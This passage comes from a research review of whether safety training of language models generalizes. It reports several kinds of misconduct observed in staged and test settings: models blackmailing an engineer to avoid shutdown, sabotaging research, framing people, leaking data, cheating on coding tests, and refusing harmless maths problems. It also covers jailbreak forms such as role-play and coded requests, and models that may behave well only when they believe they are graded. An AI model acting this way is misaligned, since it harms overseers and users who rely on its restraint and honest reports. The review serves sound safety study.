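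Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the best constitution for broad training may not be the one whose effects extend furthest. After broad training, the model trained on good character was the safest, with 4.4% harmful answers. After harassment training, the model trained on consequences did better, with 18.5% harmful answers against 22.0% for the good-character model. The significance test overstates the certainty of this lead because it counted five answers to the same request as independent. If each of the 240 requests counts once, the 3.5-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Safety training still clearly reduced harmful answers, from 92% to 36% or less.

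The study used one small model and trained it by imitation, once for each combination of constitution and training set. The grader counted every refusal as safe, and the study did not measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests.

### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the data in a realistic reinforcement learning run with conversations designed to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on standard data only.

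In one conversation, a user cannot find a clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier. The reward depends on written criteria, including retracting the claim and not inventing sources. This training rewards good conduct and has no separate cost or budget.

The researchers compared the two models on 53 evaluations developed independently of the training conversations. These covered deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and other behaviour. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

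To see whether the gains depended on the topics used in training, the researchers left out all conversations about health and science. The model still improved on health evaluations. They also trained a model with added conversations only about health, and it beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of those gains and one loss were significant. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a surprisingly large gain from conversations about health, although 0.400 is still a poor score.

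The gains came from the reward, not just the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten evaluations with the original reward, but on none when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

However, a new topic may still involve the same kind of harm. Admitting that a medical source does not exist and admitting that a program does not work both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share such features with the training data. Leaving honesty out of the trained traits and then testing for deception would be closer to the unmarked flower bed.

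The gains may also be smaller in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap may arise because the other tests are artificial, but the two groups may also measure different things.

### Later attempts to undo the training

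Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement persisted when they pushed the model towards harmful behaviour. They first prompted the models to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting for careful medical advice helped both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model less responsive to instructions.

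They then trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Before any of this reinforcement learning | After training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

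The model trained on the traits still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to its other behaviour. This suggests the training made good conduct harder to undo.

This comparison is weaker than those in the other experiments because the model in the left-hand column had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The model in the right-hand column had received both the conversations about traits and a large amount of ordinary training. The researchers note that the ordinary training might have produced some of the resistance. Khursheed and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because their model resisted harmful training for about as long without a rule against harm in its constitution as with one.

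### Refusing without judging

A model can learn to give fewer harmful answers without learning to tell which answers are harmful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, using three open models that reason in writing before they answer. They collected answers that the models had given to disguised harmful requests before safety training. They then gave each trained model the safety rules, a request and one of these answers, and asked whether the answer was safe.

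The researchers compared several kinds of training. STAR-1 is supervised fine-tuning on safe reasoning and answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded safe answers. Their own method, SInternal, trained the models only to judge answers. The table gives averages over the three models. "Disguised requests" come from a separate test collection, and "harmless requests" are ones that a model might easily mistake for harmful.

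| Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Score for judging answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 63.7 | 94.1% |
| STAR-1 | 29.2% | 48.5 | 86.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.1% | 64.3 | 97.2% |
| SInternal | 20.1% | 88.1 | 93.2% |

The judging score is an F1 score, which combines how many of the relevant cases a model flags with how often its flags are correct. Random guessing would score about 62.

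STAR-1 reduced harmful answers but made all three models worse at judging, with scores below chance. Reinforcement learning reduced harmful answers by two thirds. It improved the judging score in two models and lowered it in the third, leaving the average close to chance. The trained models may therefore respond mostly to features of the request, without working out whether an answer would do harm.

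This is the reverse of the failure that Zhou and colleagues found in computer-use agents, which often recognized a danger and went ahead anyway. But a low score for judging could also mean that safety training had damaged the models' ability to follow the judging instructions. Asking the models to judge something unrelated to safety, such as whether an answer is polite, would help rule this out.

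SInternal provides evidence that training a model to judge its own answers can make its behaviour safer. The model wrote eight answers to each training request, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a critique and a verdict for selected answers, and the model learned to reproduce these critiques and verdicts. After training on about 6,000 such examples, none of which contained an instruction to refuse anything, harmful answers to disguised requests fell from 47.6% to 20.1%. The critiques were important to this result, since the largest model gave harmful answers 46.8% of the time when trained on verdicts alone, compared with 19.2% with the full method.

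The judging score of 88.1 probably overstates how well SInternal judges, because Claude Sonnet 4 also supplied the correct verdicts for the test. The fall in harmful answers is more credible, since a different model graded those.

Part of the improvement may come from the model writing safety checks in its reasoning. On one set of disguised requests, the share of responses with such a check rose from 16.0% to 50.4%, and nearly all responses with a check were safe. But among responses without one, the share that were safe also rose, from about 17% to 58% based on the published totals, so these checks cannot explain all of the improvement.

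### From written refusals to tool calls

Before 2025, refusals often failed when users reworded a harmful request. Models have since become better at refusing in text, but they may still take an action they have refused in writing. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that six leading models of early 2026 sometimes declined a request in words and still made the forbidden tool call.

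Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether refusal training without tools carries over to requests that involve them. They trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 new harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page.

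In three models, the training clearly carried over. Llama 3.1 8B called the tool for 70% of the harmful requests before training and about 51% afterwards. The rate fell from 85% to about 30% in Hermes 3 and from 90% to about 28% in Mistral Nemo. All three still used the tool for roughly 95% or more of harmless requests to summarize the same pages.

The other four models show how easily such a result can mislead. Granite 3.1 and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen 2.5 produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but it also used the tool less often for harmless requests (81%, down from 100%). Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once with the same settings, so they present the successes as a pilot result.

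Fewer tool calls also don't guarantee less harm. Before this training, Mistral 7B called the tool for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly using information from its earlier training. The training experiment counted tool calls and did not measure how many final answers were harmful.

Before adding any refusal training, Nawal and colleagues also rewrote 147 harmful requests to make either the topic or the requested action neutral. Making the action neutral increased tool calls by an average of 19 points, and making the topic neutral increased them by 8. Six of the seven models also fetched nearly every page when the user asked for protective or educational help on the same harmful topic. These models were therefore responding to more than the topic. But changing the action also changes the wording, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were responding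 to harmful aims or to the phrases that usually express them.

### How much of this is caution?

A model that refuses everything avoids every kind of harm, including kinds it has never seen. In an extreme case, a model that Xue and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests also refused 96% of maths problems. It complied with at most 1.4% of the harmful requests in each of three test collections, compared with 80–86% before training. Testing it only on harmful requests would have suggested nearly perfect generalization.

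Xue and colleagues then replaced the 22,000 general-purpose examples in that training with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones. The new model refused only 1% of the maths problems and complied with 2–8% of the harmful requests. It therefore kept most of its restraint without the blanket refusals. But it still refused 59% of a set of harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, compared with 17% before safety training.

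This makes Del Pinal and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Half of their training examples were helpful answers, which should make a model less likely to refuse everything. But 22,000 ordinary examples were not enough to prevent this in Xue and colleagues' experiment. Without a test on harmless requests, nobody can tell how much of the improvement on chemical harm or misinformation came from the model becoming more cautious in general.

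Caution explains less of the results for the three reasoning models. STAR-1 reduced the share of harmless requests they answered from 94% to 86% on average, but reinforcement learning raised it to 97% while reducing harmful answers further. Its reward gave no credit for refusing a harmless request, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

In OpenAI's study, the model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. The increase was concentrated in evaluations where refusing may be appropriate. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, a small absolute increase but almost double the rate.

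To remove the effect of refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals can therefore explain only part of the improvement.

A model can also be cautious without refusing. In one example, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asks only for calming films. The comparison model suggests some. The model trained on the traits also suggests films, but first it warns of a real danger, that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and advises the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist.

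### A character learned in pretraining

If training reduces harm in new categories without making a model refuse everything, it may have taught the model a general disposition to avoid harm. It may also have brought out a character that the model had already learned from human writing. The second explanation became prominent through research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

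In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts that the model then said it was willing to kill humans and wanted to take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not have this effect, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and what the code implied about its author also seemed to matter.

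The persona selection model offers an explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version in which a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Secretly insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters and their other behaviour.

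A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the malicious character, and each insecure program is twice as likely to come from a malicious programmer as from a careful one. Ten such programs multiply the malicious character's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the two characters become about equally likely. If a user needs insecure code for a class, a careful programmer would write it too, so the odds hardly change. Real training does not calculate these odds, but it can have a similar effect.

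The same reasoning applies to refusals. A conscientious character is more likely than a careless one to refuse to help ruin a colleague's reputation, and would probably also refuse to help make a poison. Training a model on five hundred refusals about harassment could therefore change how it responds to requests about chemicals, even without teaching it anything new about chemicals. A fearful character would also refuse to help with harassment, so the same training might also make the model more cautious in general.

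To look for signs of specific characters, Del Pinal and colleagues showed their models 360 statements about ethics and asked whether they would say each one. Before safety training, the model agreed with 61% of the statements typical of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare, and 63% of those typical of an ethics of duty. After safety training on harassment with the constitution based on consequences, it agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements and 32% of the duty-based ones. With the constitution based on forbidden acts, it agreed with 35% and 96%.

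The researchers take this as evidence that even narrow training can bring out a distinctive ethical character. But the training answers also contained the language of each theory. One answer about a colleague's reputation, for example, says that nobody may use innocent people merely as a means, and another says that integrity brings the best long-term outcome for everyone. A model that had learned to repeat such phrases would also be more likely to agree with similar statements. Testing the models on practical decisions, with no ethical vocabulary in the prompt, would be stronger evidence.

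The persona explanation has more direct evidence in the case of bad behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns of activity inside four open models that became stronger after harmful training. Some were related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A similar search for the sources of good behaviour after refusal training would be useful.

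The explanation remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two other groups of theories, which emphasize the intent implied by the training data and properties of the training process. In research that *Follow the Gradient* summarizes, training reached a general tendency towards misalignment more easily than one confined to a single task, and the general tendency was more stable. If the same is true of good behaviour, a model without a character might still learn to avoid harm in general, because that is easier than learning to avoid only harassment.

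A single disposition should affect many kinds of behaviour, so models' results on different evaluations should be correlated. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by comparing OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107. One common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance. These results fit several loosely related tendencies better than one general disposition, although noisy evaluations would also weaken the correlations.

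A persona could still amount to an internalized constraint. If the character holds back because an act would hurt someone, the model also holds back for as long as it simulates that character. The strength of the constraint then depends on how easily something else can displace the character. OpenAI's experiments with harmful prompts and harmful training suggest that training can make the character harder to displace. However, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a character will be, or whether the character will account for all of a model's behaviour.

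Such inconsistencies may appear when a model moves from conversation to action. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a 2025 study of a model that had become broadly misaligned. Standard safety training made it behave well on chat-like prompts, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. The training may have brought out a well-behaved character only in conversation, which would make the good behavior a habit tied to the training setting.

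## Which kinds of safety training generalize furthest?

Models that behave well in chat do not always behave well when they can take actions. In tests Anthropic staged in 2025, Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for training that would fix more than the blackmail. The researchers measured progress with honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that offer a model a harmful way to reach its goal. Most of their figures are averages across three of these evaluations, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

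They argue that where safety training gives no guidance, Claude acts as its pretraining text led it to expect an AI to act, and that many of those expectations come from science fiction. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, so some of its restraint seems to have depended on the AI being presented as Claude. Misconduct also fell during ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts against the rival explanation that some reward had encouraged it.

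### Declining a honeypot, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did not take the unethical option. This reduced misconduct on the honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

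They then had the model write the training responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The model declined the honeypot in both sets of examples, but in the new set it more often explained its decision in ethical terms. After training on the new set, misconduct fell to about 3%.

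In another set of examples, which contained no honeypots, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. One user protects a regional power grid and wants automatic defences to act on more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses an earlier blackout, suggests a tiered system, and says the operations teams and the company's leadership should be involved in choosing the threshold.

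| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots declined | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots declined with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples were therefore about 28 times as efficient as the honeypots, although they were much less like the test.

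The content of the advice mattered far more than its format. Before training, Claude compared each piece of advice with Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the advice's distance from the test cannot explain why it worked.

This also complicates the lesson that reasons matter more than actions. The honeypot experiment is fairly good evidence for that lesson because it changed the explanation and kept the decision the same. Rewriting the advice, however, could have changed both what Claude recommended and why. An experiment that kept the recommendations and replaced only the reasons would separate the two effects.

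### Near zero on one test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the artificial honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

This result is what we would expect if the model had learned only to avoid measured cost. The training examples shared several features, such as a forceful goal in the instructions and a convenient way to cheat. A model that had learned to hold back when these features appeared together would pass the blackmail test but do worse on tests with fewer of them. If the model had learned to avoid harming people for its own ends, the improvement should have carried over to other recognizable harms.

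The released models also differed in size and in other training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of safety training. Kutasov and colleagues' trials with Sonnet 4 are better controlled because they all started from the same model. Training on honeypots barely improved scores on the broader automated assessment of misconduct, while training on the 3 million tokens of advice produced the best overall score.

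Training on the honeypots also made them less useful as a test, because Anthropic could no longer infer much from a low blackmail rate about how the model would behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky for that reason. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in a later study it looked for failures in a wide range of new simulated deployments and again found concerning behaviour.

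### Reasons for refusing

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on reasons helps a model handle ordinary harmful requests. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 5,000 illegal requests and 30,000 helpful examples. One copy learned to refuse the illegal requests without explanation. The other learned to reason about the request, rate the safety of its own reasoning, and then refuse. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning using a list of guidelines, which the researchers removed before training.

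Both copies refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but they differed when the requests were disguised. The table, based on the results in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, shows how often each copy gave a harmful answer.

| Form of the request | Trained on bare refusals | Trained on reasoning and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 4% |
| Supposed secret code | 58% | 0% |
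| Past tense | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasive argument | 92% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues argue that a bare refusal is too vague a training signal. The model learns what to write but not which feature of the request matters, so it can rely on a superficial one.

However, reasoning helped more when the model acted on it. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only to reason in steps still gave harmful answers to 30% of the role-play requests. Training it to reflect on safety as well reduced this to 11%, and training it to base its final answer on its own safety ratings reduced it to 4.5%. One model that was not trained to use its ratings described its draft as extremely harmful and gave it a safety score of zero, but still helped to plan a violent protest.

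Wang and colleagues also believe that the refusal-trained model already contained the knowledge needed to refuse. When they drew up to 128 answers to each disguised request and counted the attack as a failure if any answer was safe, the attacks' success rate fell by 60% on average. This standard is generous, because a model that answers safely only 4% of the time has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.96¹²⁸) of producing at least one safe answer in 128.

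Adding a new guideline about role-play to the prompt produced more convincing evidence. Under an attack in which another program keeps rewording the request, harmful answers fell from 68% to 14% in the model trained to reason, but stayed at 96% in the model trained on refusals alone. The first model could evidently apply a relevant principle when given one.

The study checked that the models could still code, do maths and use tools. It did not report how often they refused harmless requests that look harmful, so some of the gain may come from general caution. Two methods that directly change a model's internal activations did better than reasoning on the past-tense and persuasive requests, so explicit reasons are not the only way to make a model robust.

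### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training scores each answer on safety and helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues compared it with refusal training in two models similar to o4-mini, which shared the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data.

The comparison used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained on the safety of its answers was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts, whose purpose is unclear, and the two were about equally safe on benign and openly malicious prompts. One would expect this pattern if refusal training had taught the other model to rely on signs of bad intent, which dual-use prompts lack.

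Its remaining mistakes were also less serious. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of its answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and gave the worst safety rating a third less often. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although Yuan and colleagues think most of these extra failures were minor.

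The test prompts covered the same broad categories as the policy behind the training, such as illegal acts, hate and private information. The comparison therefore shows that a model can depend less on cues in the request, but not that it would avoid a kind of harm the graders had never penalized.

Yuan and colleagues changed both the examples and the reward, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. In Gemini models, the examples seem to account for most of the result. Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual examples, and compared them with the production models, which had also received other training such as reinforcement learning. The scores were very similar on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a coding task that tempts models to cheat.

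The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. It suggests that Google could change Gemini's behavior most easily through the examples, but it doesn't show which examples matter. Two models can also get the same score for different reasons.

### Tools that the model never needed

Chat training may teach a model to refuse only in chat, as tests by Gupta and colleagues suggested. As a simple remedy, Anthropic tried making the chat training look less like plain chat.

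Kutasov and colleagues started from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it on harmful requests from users. In some of the training, they added tool descriptions to the prompt and made the background instructions longer and more varied. Some of these instructions described situations where helping might seem acceptable. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for it.

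Performance on the honeypots improved faster with these additions, a gain Kutasov and colleagues describe as small but significant. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

This is probably because the additions broke a link between the setting and the rule. A delivery robot that has only ever spared flower beds while its cargo rack was empty may treat the empty rack as a condition for sparing them. Carrying a rake on some of its rounds would weaken that link, even if the robot never used it.

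### Documents that change what examples teach

Training examples can be consistent with more than one motive. Before training on those examples, developers can try to teach the model the intended motive by training it on articles, stories and other documents about how it should behave and why. Anthropic calls this synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), because a language model writes the documents. Other researchers call it midtraining when it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

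*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the idea with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on documents about a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained such preferences by the value of affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American culture. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese, which fit either explanation. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

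They then tried the method on an e-mail agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained why fear of shutdown distorts judgement and why good ends do not justify every means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The later examples were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, with no tools.

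| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5 32B | Misconduct, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone produced much worse results than these. Adding documents to the examples also let the models reach the same level with 10 to 60 times fewer examples. But when Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 many more examples with written reasoning, misconduct fell to near zero with or without documents, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped.

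The test's format was far from that of the examples, but the test and the documents both concerned an AI that might be shut down or replaced. The experiment shows that restraint can carry over from conversation to action. It provides much less evidence about harms that neither the documents nor the examples discussed.

Li and colleagues also compared three written codes that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules, making it about as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

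In Anthropic's larger experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large collection of these, followed by a small amount of general chat training, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were based on blackmail or the other honeypots.

### Why did OpenAI's documents do so little?

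OpenAI tried a similar idea in March 2026 and got a much less encouraging result. It used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The documents describe AIs choosing a good option over a bad one and their reasons for doing so. In that paper, adding the documents to the training text reduced the share of bad choices on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%.

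Tice and colleagues had generated the documents from the test questions, averaging about 2,800 per question. But the improvement was just as large on 1,503 other questions for which they wrote no documents. Bad choices on those fell from 40% to 6%. After ordinary chat and safety training, and with a prompt to behave well, the rate of bad choices on the original questions was 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

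OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither set. All three were then trained in maths, coding and reasoning. The multiple-choice results came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' study. In most chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs behaved about equally well. On average across the agent tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

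The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making good choices in scenarios taken from the test questions | General chat and safety examples | Multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | Part of the same collection | Maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agent tasks |
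| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | General chat examples | Blackmail scenarios |
| Li and colleagues | Principles about shutdown and goals, with reasons | Conversations that follow the principles | An e-mail agent facing replacement |

OpenAI left safety training out of its experiment to isolate the effect of the documents, and this probably helps explain its result. Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only together with examples of the intended behaviour. If documents mainly influence how a model interprets such examples, they will have little effect without them. The omission cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with only documents and general chat examples.

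Generalization may also depend on which AI the documents describe. The documents about Claude's constitution describe the model being trained, while OpenAI's describe various fictional AIs. A model could learn from a story how an AI called Astra behaves without adopting that behavior itself. But some of Anthropic's stories also featured fictional AIs, and training on 14 million tokens of them reduced misconduct in honeypots. Nobody has compared the Anthropic and OpenAI collections in the same model.

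Where the tests overlap, the results conflict less than they first appear to. Blackmail was one of the few scenarios in which OpenAI's copy trained on good AIs did better than the copy trained on bad ones. The difference disappeared in tests such as deception in everyday chat and cheating on impossible coding problems. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim success there either, and say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

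OpenAI's documents about bad AIs were a valuable control. On every chat test, both copies trained on documents about AI conduct, good or bad, did at least as well as the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject more prominent to the models, and notes that they might also have made the models better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's 65% and 19% compare documents with no documents, so either effect could have contributed to the difference. A comparison with constitution documents that recommend the opposite conduct would be more informative.

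### Knowing the rules and following them

A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues tested models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitution documents. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had internalized the content to some extent.

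This correlation is weak evidence, because models trained on more documents could improve on all three measures for separate reasons. The same study found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In tests where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the models' choices matched the motive in their documents about 90% of the time.

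Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it in only 13% of cases. Yet it still recalled the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before. Tests of knowledge and stated values therefore could not distinguish a model that followed the charter from one that mostly ignored it.

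As in CoinRun, a small share of examples that separate two motives outweighed much more evidence that fits both, but here those examples worked against the motive the researchers wanted. The 2% also made the model's restraint depend on price. Before, the model followed the charter however much more the fair crew cost, but afterwards it did so less often as the extra cost rose.

Baines and colleagues also came close to testing whether models avoid harms that training did not mark. The charter had seven deciding clauses, and the later examples demonstrated only five. Models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The other two clauses appeared only in the documents, which raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying these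 clauses with documents that only described the clauses.

The documents' effect also depended on the method of later training. In one model, they raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised training came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning came next and the model answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned first, some models quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

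Anthropic found that the gains from its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Developers therefore cannot assume that a disposition will survive later training that doesn't reinforce it.

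### Results from other laboratories

Researchers outside the company that first reported these findings have confirmed some of them. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and got nearly the same rates of misconduct. They also repeated the later training on Qwen2.5 and found misconduct rates of 6% with the documents and 44% without them. When 2% of the examples showed the opposite of the intended behaviour, these rates rose to 31% and 65%. The documents still helped, but offered much less protection than the original study had suggested.

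The cheese experiment held up less well. If documents change what the examples teach, they should have a larger effect when the examples follow than when they don't. Baines and colleagues therefore calculated:

(effect of documents with cheese examples) − (effect of documents without them)

In Llama, the documents raised pro-American answers by 16 points more when the cheese examples followed than when they didn't. For affordability, Llama showed no clear effect. Across six models and two values, the difference was clearly or marginally positive in seven of twelve cases. In several cases, the documents changed the model's opinions just as much without the cheese examples.

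Google DeepMind adapted the methods of both Anthropic studies to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on advice-style conversations improved the model on all four safety tests, none of which closely resembled the training. In two of the tests the model used tools, and in two a second model pressured it over several turns. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but for weeks the team saw no benefit from it, and it often damaged the model's other abilities. Early models could also list the desired traits before they showed those traits in conversation.

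In the same project, reasonable examples taught the model a bad rule. To encourage sensible initiative, the team wrote conversations in which the model asked for clarification of vague questions. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" It had not learned to ask only when a question was vague. Mixing in ordinary conversations that didn't involve the trait helped.

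Training that explains why an act is wrong has done better than training on the act alone in work at Anthropic, in Wang and colleagues' experiment and, with some reservations, in Baines and colleagues' replication of Li's experiment. Training on situations unlike those in the test has worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning on beneficial traits fits the same pattern. The evidence that variety itself helps is weaker, because studies that make training more varied usually change its content as well.

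Other claims rest on a single company's models and tests. Only Anthropic's data support the fall from 22% to 15% and 3%, the benefit of unused tools, and the contrast between Sonnet 4.5 and later models. The controlled comparison of safe completions with refusal training comes only from OpenAI. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and cannot fully explain why their methods work. They caution that other companies may get different results because their base models differ or because Anthropic has not described every detail.

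## Does good behaviour depend on the model's belief that it is being graded?

Companies judge their safety training mostly by tests, and a capable model may suspect it is being tested. A reward-seeking model would do well on these tests because it avoids harmful acts whenever it expects a grader to penalize them.

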